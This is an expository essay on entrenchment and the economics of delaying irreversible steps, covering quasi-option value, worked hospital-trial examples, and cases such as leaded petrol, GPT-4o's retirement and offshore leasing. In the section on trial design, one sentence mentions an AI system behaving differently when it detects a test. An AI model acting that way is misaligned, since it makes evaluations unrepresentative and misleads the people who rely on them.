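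Filling stations could sell the two fuels side by side, so every new car reduced the use of lead immediately, whereas a railway gained little by replacing a few wagons. Nobody had to scrap a car that still worked, and refineries had other ways to prevent knocking. Perhaps most important, the converter gave car manufacturers, who had relied on lead for decades, a strong reason to abandon it. The need for parts to fit together normally protects an old technology, but here it favoured the new one.

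Still, the American ban came 71 years after the conference. It also did nothing for people whom lead had already harmed as children, so the control cost leaves out some of the harm of acting late. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Even software that a company runs on its own computers, and can replace overnight, can become hard to change once people depend on it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in its chatbot ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, a model it had launched in May 2024. Some users had built working routines around the old model, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and described its disappearance as the loss of a friend. Users protested loudly, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

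In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and so couldn't choose it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent was still hundreds of thousands of people.

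Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't give way. As with petrol, the old and new versions had been available side by side, here for six months, and many people had switched on their own. OpenAI had also changed its newer models during that time, so it's hard to know how much the overlap contributed. The company could withdraw GPT-4o only because it had never published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing them would have let other people run their own copies.

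Firms can come to depend on AI by building other software on top of it or by losing the staff who could do the work without it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. This figure measures use rather than dependence, so a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that couldn't process an order without AI. To measure entrenchment, Eurostat would have to ask firms how long they would need to go back to working without AI, and what that would cost.

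## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Changing a technology is expensive once people depend on it, so it can be worth delaying the step that makes them dependent. But people go without the technology's benefits while they wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to weigh the value of waiting against those lost benefits, as did Claude Henry the same year.

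A standard example is a piece of wild land that somebody wants to develop. Under a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the development should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its costs. But even if every figure is right, it may be better to wait if the development is permanent and people will know more about the land's value in a few years.

### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out a compact version of the argument. In period one, a decision maker either takes an irreversible step (x₁ = 1) or does not (x₁ = 0). Someone who takes the step cannot undo it in period two, so x₂ must also be 1, while someone who waits can choose again.

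The total benefit is u₁(x₁) in the first period plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second. The Greek letter θ stands for whatever is uncertain at the start, such as whether a plan has a serious flaw. E means the expected value over everything θ might turn out to be. Taking the step now is then worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

The worth of postponing it depends on what the decision maker will know in period two. If θ comes to light before the second choice, postponing is worth

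Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}].

The l stands for learning. For each possible θ the decision maker picks the better action, and the formula averages the results. If nothing comes to light, the decision maker has to pick one action for every θ, and postponing is worth

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

The two formulas differ only in the order of E and max. Vˡ(0) can't be smaller than Vᵖ(0), because somebody who learns θ can ignore it and do what they would have done without it. Never taking the step is worth Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

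Traeger builds four measures from these values:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | The gain from acting now instead of never |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | What learning adds, given that the step is put off |
| Simple option value (SOV) | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | What it is worth to be able to act later, without learning anything |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) | max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)} | The gain from choosing between now and later instead of between now and never |

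Acting now is better than postponing if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left side into the net present value. The right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. So the rule is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

The conventional rule requires only that NPV be greater than zero.

### The hospital plan

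A hospital group asks an AI system to plan a new way of ordering drugs. The plan would end the group's wholesaler contracts, permanently shut down the old ordering system and rely on software that predicts what each ward will need. The pharmacists who review the plan can't tell whether the predictions will be accurate in a bad winter, and they estimate a 70% chance that the plan is sound.

Starting now yields 5 in period one. In period two, it yields 100 if the plan is sound and loses 200 if the plan is flawed. The figures could be in millions of pounds and include an allowance for harm to patients. Suppose also that another hospital group has just adopted the same software, so everybody will know in a year whether it works.

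| Choice | If the plan is sound (0.7) | If it is flawed (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 105 | −195 | 15 |
| Postpone, learn, then decide | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Postpone, learn nothing, then adopt | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group should wait, because the quasi-option value (70 − 10 = 60) and the simple option value (10) total 70, far more than the net present value of 15. A conventional analysis would favor going ahead because the net present value is positive.

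The 60 comes from the three cases in ten in which the group learns of the flaw in time to avoid losing 200. By waiting, the group gives up the 5 it would have earned in the first year. The conventional rule would approve the plan as soon as the chance that it is sound exceeded 65 per cent. If waiting a year will show whether the plan is sound, the pharmacists should start now only if they are more than 97.5 per cent sure that it is, because only then is the expected loss from a flaw smaller than the 5 they would give up by waiting.

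The Dixit-Pindyck option value is 70 − 15 = 55. It is named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. If the software company made a now-or-never offer, the hospital group should pay at most 55 to keep it open for a year.

Economists have sometimes confused the Dixit-Pindyck value with the quasi-option value. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two were equivalent, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that they differ. In the hospital example, the quasi-option value is everything that learning adds to a postponed plan, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is only the amount by which waiting to learn improves on the group's best alternative, which is to start now with an expected value of 15.

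Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now has a net present value of 600. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates that waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids owning a factory whose widgets sell for 100. In this example, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227.

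That paper finds little practical use for the quasi-option value. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler rule, since a positive figure means "wait", but he prefers the other two measures for showing why. This seems a good reason for someone reviewing a plan to keep the measures separate, because a figure of 55 doesn't show how much of the case for waiting depends on news that may never come.

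### What the value depends on

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for a quasi-option value to exist. The outcome must be uncertain, the step must be irreversible, and information must arrive in time for the next decision. Changing one condition at a time in the hospital example shows why each matters.

| Change | Start now | Postpone | Better choice |
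|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 70 | Postpone |
| The chance that the plan is sound is 0.98 | 99 | 98 | Start now |
| The group can drop a flawed plan in period two, before it does any harm and at no cost | 75 | 70 | Start now |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 15 | 10 | Start now |

With a 98 per cent chance of success, the quasi-option value is still positive, but it has shrunk to 4, less than the year's benefit that the group would give up. If the group can drop the plan freely, it can start now, collect the 5 and still avoid the loss. If waiting teaches nothing, the group faces the same gamble a year later and has merely lost 5. (The OECD notes that some economists consider irreversibility less important than the other two conditions.)

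Reviewers can easily overlook the third condition, because a delay feels cautious whether or not anybody learns from it. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) models learning by waiting, in which what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this "a very important assumption" of their model.

Their example is a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It is a perennial, so a crop bred from it wouldn't need replanting every year, and it is immune to several major viruses. Botanists found it through a deliberate search. They can study it only while it survives, and ploughing up its habitat would teach them nothing about it.

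Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. The option value is still $328 million, so developers should wait unless the immediate benefit of development exceeds that of preservation by more than this amount. An analyst who ignored the chance of learning more would let them start even if the immediate benefit were only a dollar greater.

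The assumption that waiting alone brings new information often fails for new technologies, as it did for the chemicals that build up in animals' bodies. If no other hospital had adopted the ordering software, the pharmacists would probably learn little by waiting a year. They would need to run their own trial, an option this model leaves out.

Few estimates exist of how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more of them. This uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people wanted compensation for committing at once instead of taking a year to learn more. The compensation came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement.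 Only 158 people took part and the question was hypothetical, so the survey is better evidence that people value keeping a choice open than of how much they value it.

### Why expecting to learn doesn't always favour caution

The more people expect to learn, the less they should commit themselves now, at least when the choice is all-or-nothing, like the hospital's, and the irreversible step also fixes the later decision. Epstein (1980) proved this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better information is useless to somebody who has already committed and can't hurt somebody who has waited, so it can only make waiting more attractive.

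When the choice is how much to do, expecting to learn more can also favor doing less at first. In another of Epstein's models, a planner can turn farmland into roads but can't turn roads back into farmland. The more she expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land she paves in the first period.

Epstein then gives two cases in which the conclusion can fail. In one, a firm has to order machines now but can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. Suppose that a machine costs 3, that it needs one worker, who costs 5, and that its output will sell for either 12 or 2 with equal probability. If the firm will learn nothing before it hires, it expects to sell the output for 7 and lose 1 on each machine, so it orders none. If it will learn the price first, it can hire only when the price is 12. Each machine then earns 7 half the time, an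 average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 it costs. The firm therefore makes an irreversible purchase that it would have refused if it did not expect to learn the price before hiring.

Unlike the hospital's decision, the purchase creates a later choice. Without a machine, the firm can't use good news about the price. Epstein found that a firm that expects to learn more buys fewer machines if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't.

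In the other case, a person decides how much to spend this year and how much to save, knowing that she will learn more about investment returns before she invests her savings. Spending is irreversible, which gives her a reason to spend less now and have more to invest once she knows more. But the information will also help her invest better, so she has less reason to worry about the future and more reason to spend now.

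Which consideration is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. The prospect of news makes her save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, conclude that expecting to learn more is a reason to keep options open in more cases than economists had recognised, but confirm that this does not hold when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

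Epstein's exceptions matter for approving plans because few real plans are as final as the hospital's. Suppose the new software were also the only way to join a regional scheme for sharing scarce drugs, and the group expected to find out next year whether the scheme was any good. Expecting that news would be a reason to adopt the software sooner, because the group couldn't join without it. A reviewer has to check which later choices the step closes and which it opens before using the prospect of learning as an argument for delay.

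### When delay is irreversible too

In the hospital example, waiting leaves everything as it was. But if the old ordering system were causing drug shortages that harmed patients, starting now might yield 65 in the first period instead of 5. Starting now would then be worth 75, and postponing would still be worth 70. The group could adopt the plan a year later, but it couldn't undo the harm to the patients who had gone without their drugs.

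Waiting may also require spending that the group can't recover. For instance, it might have to sign a contract it can't cancel to keep the old system running for another year. In the original example, the group should start now if that contract costs more than 55.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting have effects that can't be undone. Governments that pay for equipment to cut emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be less harmful than they feared. If they wait for better science, the world warms further in the meantime, and they can't reverse that. The same logic therefore supports postponing either the spending or the emissions until people know more.

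The OECD thinks analysts can deal with this by counting the damage done during the delay. That seems right, but it means the option argument alone no longer favours either side. Somebody has to estimate both losses and how much each policy would reduce them.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability, but Collingridge argued that people deciding about a new technology usually don't have one. The pharmacists' 0.7 and the town council's 5 per cent chance of something nobody had thought of are both open to this objection. The OECD replies that waiting may reveal something about the probabilities, so the reasoning still applies.

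A stronger reply is that people can often decide with only a rough idea of the probability. The hospital group should wait if the chance that the plan is sound is below 97.5 per cent, so a pharmacist who puts it at 50 per cent and one who puts it at 90 can agree to wait. They don't need to know exactly how bad a flaw would be either. If it cost 1,000 instead of 200, they would have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure before starting now, so the case for waiting would be even stronger if they had underestimated the harm.

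This reply assumes that the year's wait will reveal the flaw. If nobody knows what to look for, the other hospital group may report a good year while the problem goes unnoticed. In this example, where the plan has a 0.7 chance of being sound, waiting is worthwhile even if the chance that the year will settle the question is only slightly above one in twelve. (Starting now is worth 15. Postponing is worth 10 without news, plus 0.6 for each percentage point of that chance.) But estimating that chance also means predicting what people will discover, which they do badly. Waiting can also cause unforeseen harms, for example if the old ordering system breaks down.

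Collingridge's objection is therefore weak when the possible loss is large, the delay does little harm, and people know roughly what they are waiting to find out. It remains serious for dangers like smog, where for decades nobody knew there was a mechanism to look for.

### The value of delay in court

The United States Department of the Interior schedules its sales of offshore oil and gas leases in five-year programmes. The programme for 2012 to 2017 planned 15 sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon non-profit, challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Center argued, among other things, that the department should have quantified the value of delay.

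The Center's lawyer, Michael Livermore, had already made the case in a law journal article, *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013). He argued that drilling decisions are often framed as now or never, and that ignoring the option to wait leads to drilling too early and avoidable environmental damage.

In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit judges agreed that every day of waiting to drill offshore deprives people of fuel they could use. But they also agreed that drilling becomes cheaper and safer with time and that people learn more about the damage it does. They wrote of "a tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision to drill", and explained in a footnote that an irreversible decision is a kind of option if the decision maker can choose when to make it.

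The judges did not require the department to calculate what that option was worth. The department had discussed delay without putting a number on its value, and had scheduled two of the Alaskan sales, in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, late in the programme, partly to leave time for gathering information. The Center didn't dispute this. To calculate the value, the department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, ocean science and alternative energy, and put a price on harms that nobody yet knew about. The judges quoted Livermore's own article on the "substantial amount of data" involved. They concluded that it was not irrational for the department to leave out the calculation, because no method for doing it was well enough established.

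The judges called their decision narrow. An agency may not drop a well-established way of calculating something just because describing it in words is more convenient, so the answer could change if economists develop a standard method. One judge dissented, but only because he thought the Center had no right to sue.

Livermore later wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy", though it left the programme in place. This is a fair account of the reasoning, and the late dates for the Chukchi and Beaufort sales suggest that even an informal discussion of delay can affect a plan. But such a discussion makes it hard to check whether the department waited long enough. In the hospital example, it could show that waiting has advantages and disadvantages, but not that one is worth 60 and the other 5.

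Drilling also requires several later approvals, first for the leases and then for the companies' plans to explore and to produce. But entrenchment can begin years before anyone drills a well because, as the judges pointed out, companies and governments base long-term plans on the programme itself.

The D.C. Circuit's *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025) relied on the earlier ruling to confirm that the department has wide freedom in choosing its methods, though the dispute was about a different kind of analysis. By then Congress had removed much of the option to wait. A July 2025 law requires the department to hold at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf by 2040, including at least two each year from 2026 to 2039. The department can still learn as time passes, but it can't respond by holding fewer sales than the law requires.

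## The value of a small first step that reveals something

If the pharmacists would learn nothing by waiting, starting the hospital plan now is worth 15 and postponing it is worth 10. The group would then do better to start now, despite a 30 per cent chance of losing 200. But it could also start in one hospital, leave the others as they are for a year, and see what happens.

### A trial in one hospital

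Suppose the group runs twenty hospitals of the same size, so each accounts for a twentieth of every figure. The trial hospital adopts the whole plan, ends its wholesaler contract and shuts down its old ordering system for good. It earns 0.25 in the first year, a twentieth of 5. If the plan is flawed, the trial hospital loses 10 and can't go back. The other nineteen adopt the plan a year later unless the trial has revealed a flaw.

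If the trial always reveals a flaw, it is worth 67.25:

| | If the plan is sound (0.7) | If it is flawed (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial hospital, first year | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trial hospital, afterwards | 5 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Other nineteen hospitals | 95 | 0 | 66.5 |
| Total | 100.25 | −9.75 | 67.25 |

Starting everywhere is worth 15, so the trial adds 52.25. This is its testing value, the gain from being able to learn by carrying out part of a plan, beyond what one would learn by waiting alone. Free news from another hospital group would have been worth slightly more, at 70, because the trial hospital faces an expected loss of 3 and earns only 0.25 in return.

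Real trials miss things. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the trial reveals a flaw if there is one, and suppose for now that it never raises a false alarm. If the trial misses a flaw, all twenty hospitals adopt the plan and the group loses the full 200. The trial is then worth

0.25 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × [d × (−10) + (1 − d) × (−200)]

= 0.25 + 70 − 60 + 0.3 × 190 × d

= 10.25 + 57d.

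This is more than 15 if 57d is more than 4.75. The 57 is the expected loss that a perfect trial would spare the other nineteen hospitals, and the 4.75 is the benefit they give up by waiting a year. The condition holds when d is above 0.083, or one in twelve, so even a poor trial is better than starting everywhere.

A trial with d = 0.5 is worth 38.75, but passing it does not show that the plan is safe. Out of 1,000 plans like this one, all 700 sound plans would pass, and so would 150 of the 300 flawed ones. That means 17.6 per cent of the plans that pass would be flawed. The group should still go ahead after a clean trial, because even with that risk the plan is worth about 45 to the other nineteen hospitals. Passing a second trial of the same quality would reduce the chance of a flaw to 9.7 per cent, provided that trial could catch what the first one missed. If the flaw appears only in bad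 winters and both trials take place in mild ones, the second would add no information.

False alarms also reduce the value of the trial. If one sound plan in ten fails the trial by bad luck and the group abandons it, the group loses 95 in 7 per cent of cases. This lowers the trial's value by 6.65, to 32.10 when d is 0.5.

### When only doing brings the news

The calculations about wild land in the previous section assumed that the planner learns by waiting. In two 1984 articles, Miller and Lad (*Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*) and the economist A. M. Freeman, working independently, considered what happens when information arrives only if people develop some of the land. They found that the planner should then develop at least a little, because if she postpones everything, she will know no more later than she does now.

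Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. The planner should therefore either develop all the land at once or develop the smallest amount possible. The hospital example gives the same answer if d doesn't depend on the size of the trial. With a perfect trial, a second hospital would bring in another 0.25 but add another expected loss of 3, so one hospital is better than two, and one ward would be better than one hospital.

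In their reply to Freeman, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1987), Fisher and Hanemann agreed with the main point, remarking that it "surely requires no algebra". But they thought its practical importance depended on whether the information comes only from development, and on how much development it takes.

Fisher and Hanemann used two examples to show that development is only sometimes necessary for learning. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast only by drilling exploratory wells. But clearing part of a forest wouldn't show biologists whether its plants have medical uses, just as with the wild maize. Fisher and Hanemann believed that decisions about wild land usually resemble the forest case, since the main uncertainty is what the land is worth if left alone. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also called *Quasi-Option Value*, adds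 that people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for holding back.

A planner should therefore look for a way to get the information without taking the step. The hospital group could run the new software alongside the old system for a year, compare its predictions with what the wards actually used, and order nothing on its advice. No hospital would be at risk, so this exercise would be worth 10 + 60d. It would beat a real trial with d = 0.5 if its own d were above 0.48, which it might easily be if the pharmacists worry only that the predictions are inaccurate. If they also worry that nurses will hoard drugs once they stop trusting the deliveries, the group will need a real trial, because the software won't affect deliveries until the hospitals use it to place orders.

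The best size for a trial depends on how much development it takes to reveal a flaw. Suppose each hospital in the trial has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a flaw, independently of the others. A trial in n hospitals then detects it with probability d = 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and is worth 10 + 0.25n + 3 × (20 − n) × d.

| Hospitals in the trial | Detection probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 27.35 |
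| 3 | 0.66 | 44.26 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 48.69 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 41.65 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 15 |

The best trial covers five hospitals. Each extra hospital makes the trial more likely to find the flaw but leaves one fewer hospital to benefit from the discovery. If all twenty join the trial, the group is almost certain to find the flaw, but no hospitals outside the trial are left to protect.

### Testing value

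Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, turned this reasoning into a general measure. Their planner may learn about the future value of a piece of land simply because time passes, with probability q, or because she develops some of it. The more she develops, the more likely she is to learn. They define the testing value as

TV = V(both) − V(waiting only),

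where V(both) is the value of her best plan when she can learn in either way, and V(waiting only) is the value of her best plan when she can learn only by waiting. The two best plans may differ, as they do in the hospital example, where the group runs a trial if it can and starts everywhere if it can't.

If the planner can learn only by waiting, her best choice is to develop all of the land or none of it. Each acre has the same expected value and the information arrives whatever she does, so if one acre is worth keeping, they all are. If she can learn by developing some of the land, it is often best to develop only part of it, for the same reason that the five-hospital trial was best. How much she should develop depends on how quickly the chance of learning rises as she develops more.

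Attanasi and Montesano assume that the detection probability rises in a straight line. If each hospital added 5 percentage points to it, the best trial would cover eleven hospitals and be worth only 27.60. This agrees with their finding that the planner should develop at least half the land when development looks better on average and only development provides information. The straight-line assumption is pessimistic for most trials, because planners usually learn more from the first hospital than from the eleventh.

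Attanasi and Montesano show that the chance to learn by doing can help conservation. If leaving the land alone is expensive, a planner who can learn only by waiting will develop all of it. If she can also learn from a test, she may develop part of it and keep the rest until she knows more. The hospital group is in this position, because the trial replaces an immediate start in twenty hospitals with a start in one. If the planner would otherwise have left all the land alone, though, the chance to test leads her to develop more.

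They also conclude that testing value rises with q, the chance that the news will arrive anyway, wherever testing value is positive. Their formulas support this only when the planner would otherwise develop everything. When she would otherwise wait, testing value falls as q rises. The hospital trial shows both effects. Suppose its d is 0.5 and news from elsewhere arrives with probability q, independently of the trial.

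| Chance of news from elsewhere (q) | Best choice without a trial | Value without a trial | Value with a trial | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start everywhere | 15 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| 0.05 | Start everywhere | 15 | 40.18 | 25.18 |
| 0.5 | Wait | 40 | 53 | 13 |
| 1 | Wait | 70 | 67.25 | 0, because the group skips the trial |

When q is low, the group would start everywhere if it couldn't run a trial, and then it couldn't use any news that arrived later. A trial leaves nineteen hospitals free to respond to that news, so each source of information makes the other more useful. When q is high, the group would wait for the news anyway, and a trial mostly duplicates it. Reviewers who expect results soon from someone else's trial therefore have less reason to run their own.

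### Why a first stage can be worth doing when the whole plan is not

So far the plan has had a positive expected value even without a trial. Suppose the pharmacists lower their estimate of the chance that it is sound to 60 per cent. Starting everywhere is now worth 5 + 60 − 80 = −15, so the group should reject the plan if it has to decide on all of it today. But a trial that always reveals any flaw is still worth 0.25 + 60 − 4 = 56.25, so the group can consistently reject the whole plan and approve its first step.

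*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, 1981) made this argument about American energy policy. After the oil embargo of 1973, politicians debated whether to launch a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. Weitzman and his colleagues thought the question should instead have been whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify investigating it further.

They explain the difference with a project in two stages, which pays nothing unless somebody completes both. For example, suppose the first stage costs 10, the second costs 100, and the expected reward is 100. Anyone who commits to both stages expects to lose 10. Now suppose the first stage will also show whether the reward is likely to be 160 or 40, with equal probability. A sensible investor will pay for the second stage only if the news is good, so the project is worth

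−10 + 0.5 × (160 − 100) = 20.

In general, the first stage is worth paying for if the expected reward plus the size of the possible surprise (here 100 + 60) exceeds the cost of the second stage plus twice the cost of the first (here 100 + 20). Half of such projects will end after the first stage, with 10 spent and no reward. The project was worth starting only because the investor could stop there, though critics may call the 10 a waste.

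Weitzman and colleagues considered a programme to develop liquid fuel from coal with $10 billion in subsidies. They used figures from 1980, when estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. They calculated that the programme was worth starting even if the fuel would probably cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. The $11 figure depends on their assumption that the programme would remove much of the uncertainty about costs. If the first plants had not reduced that uncertainty, the ordinary calculation would have applied, and the programme would have been worth starting only if the fuel was expected to cost less than oil.

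Private firms may run too few trials because a company that builds the first large plant pays for all the learning, but its competitors can use much of it. The hospital group would have benefited in the same way if another group had tried the software first.

### Many stages, and which to do first

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extended the argument to a project that somebody can review at every moment. They describe it with the expected benefit of the finished project (μ), the expected cost of finishing it (C), and the standard deviation of the benefit (σ), which measures how far the result is likely to be from the expected one. They assume that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that when half the money is left to spend, half of the original σ is left too. The funder should then continue if

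C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In words, take many such numbers, discard all those below μ, and continue if the average of the rest is at least C. Weitzman and his colleagues admit that there is no simple story behind the formula, but its results are easy to read. If finishing the project will cost another 100, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above these levels:

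| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | About 79 |
| 100 | About 30 |
| 125 | About 0 |
| 200 | About −104 |

In the last row, the project is worth funding even though finishing it would probably do harm. The funder doesn't expect to finish it, and is paying for the chance that the next results will be much better than expected.

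This rule could justify almost any first stage if people exaggerated how much they would learn from it, and such exaggeration is hard to detect in advance. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the funder knows beforehand how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and that beliefs change gradually, so their formula doesn't cover projects in which news comes as a sudden breakthrough or setback. Both assumptions are reasonable for an engine that engineers improve bit by bit, but much less so for a danger like smog, where people learned nothing for decades and then a great deal at once.

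Their advice about the order of stages doesn't depend on the formula. If the stages can be done in any order, those that reveal the most for each pound should come first. Suppose a plan must pass two tests, one that costs £10 and stops half of all plans and one that costs £50 and stops one in ten. Running the cheap test first costs an average of £10 + 0.5 × £50 = £35, while running the expensive one first costs £50 + 0.9 × £10 = £59 for the same information. Aircraft designers follow this principle when they test small models in a wind tunnel, which removes much of the uncertainty long before they have spent most of the money.

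Some stages only provide information. A seismic survey produces no oil, but it can be worth paying for even if drilling without it would lose money on average. Roberts and Weitzman also consider a planner who must build a power station and can't decide between coal and nuclear power. She should do more research when the two look equally good, because a small piece of news is then most likely to change her choice.

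Dividing a plan into ever more stages adds little. In the model, review is endless, but Weitzman and his colleagues suspect that, for practical purposes, "3 or 4 is just like infinity". A reviewer deciding where to put a few gates should therefore worry more about what each stage will reveal than about how many there are.

### Costs that only building reveals

In these models the benefit is uncertain, but the cost may be too. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two reasons. Nobody knows how difficult a project will be until they try it, which he calls technical uncertainty. The prices of labour and materials, or the regulations a builder must meet, may also change whether or not anybody is building.

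His example of technical uncertainty is a project that is certain to pay $2.8 once it is finished. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3, so a firm that had to commit to the whole project would turn it down. But if the firm can stop after the first phase, it will not spend $4 on a second phase to receive $2.8. Starting the first phase then has an expected value of −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.4. Waiting would not help, because the firm can learn the cost only by building.

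In his other example, a project pays $3.2 and costs $3 today, but next year it will cost $2 or $4 with equal probability. Building now earns $0.2. Waiting and building only if the cost falls earns 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = $0.6 on average, assuming no interest. Here the firm learns the cost without doing anything, so it should wait.

A nuclear power station involves both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows how hard a given station will be to build, which is a reason to begin. But regulations may change during the work, and that favors waiting. Pindyck notes that preliminary engineering studies can sometimes reduce technical uncertainty too. As with running the hospital software alongside the old system, it's worth asking before construction begins whether a study would be enough.

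### What a useful first step requires

A first step is useful only if it resembles the later steps, reveals their flaws before the next gate, can do only limited harm, and leaves somebody able to act on the result. The perfect hospital trial meets all these conditions. Each row below changes one thing about that trial. For comparison, starting everywhere is worth 15.

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Value |
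|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.25 + 57 × 1 | 67.25 |
| Two flaws in five appear only when all twenty hospitals use the plan | 10.25 + 57 × 0.6 | 44.45 |
| Flaws appear only after the group has decided about the other hospitals | 10.25 + 57 × 0 | 10.25 |
| A flaw costs 100 during the trial instead of 10 | 67.25 − 0.3 × 90 | 40.25 |
| The group ignores half of the flaws that the trial reveals | 10.25 + 57 × 0.5 | 38.75 |

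A trial's location can make it unlike the later steps. Managers like to hold trials in their best hospital, where experienced pharmacists notice strange orders and correct them by telephone. The software then looks better than it would in an understaffed hospital. An AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test creates a similar problem. Choosing an ordinary hospital, or a badly run one, would raise d at almost no cost.

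A trial in one hospital can't reveal flaws that appear only at full scale. If the software in one hospital predicts an outbreak of flu and orders extra antiviral drugs, the wholesaler can deliver them, but if the software in twenty hospitals does this on the same morning, the wholesaler runs out. If two in five of the possible flaws are of this kind, a clean trial leaves a 14.6 per cent chance of a flaw (0.12 ÷ 0.82). Repeating the trial in the same hospital for ten years wouldn't lower that chance, but a larger trial might. If five hospitals were enough to expose the shortage, a trial in five that caught every flaw would be worth 56.25, compared with 44.45 for the trial in one. If it takes all twenty, no smaller trial can expose it, and the group has to rely on a calculation of the wholesaler's stock or a simulation of the orders.

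A trial can inform the decision to expand only if it reveals a flaw before that decision is made. If the software fails only in bad winters and the group decides in September after a mild one, the trial is worth 10.25, which is less than starting everywhere. In such cases, delaying the decision often loses little. Waiting another year would forgo 4.75 in benefits at the other nineteen hospitals, but if that year were sure to bring a bad winter, it would save them an expected 57. But few trials last long enough to reveal harms that take decades to develop, like those of chemicals that build up in fat.

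The harm a trial can do depends more on what it affects than on its apparent size. If one wholesaler contract covers the whole group, the trial hospital can't end its part without disrupting the rest, and a flaw might cost 100. The trial would still be worth running. A perfect trial remains better than starting everywhere until a flaw during the trial costs about 184, almost as much as the full 200. But some small steps can do unlimited harm. A laboratory that makes a lethal flu virus spread between mammals may use only a few ferrets, yet one escape could start a pandemic. If a flaw in the hospital trial could cost 1,000, the trial would be worth −229.75 however much it revealed, and the group should run neither the trial nor the plan.

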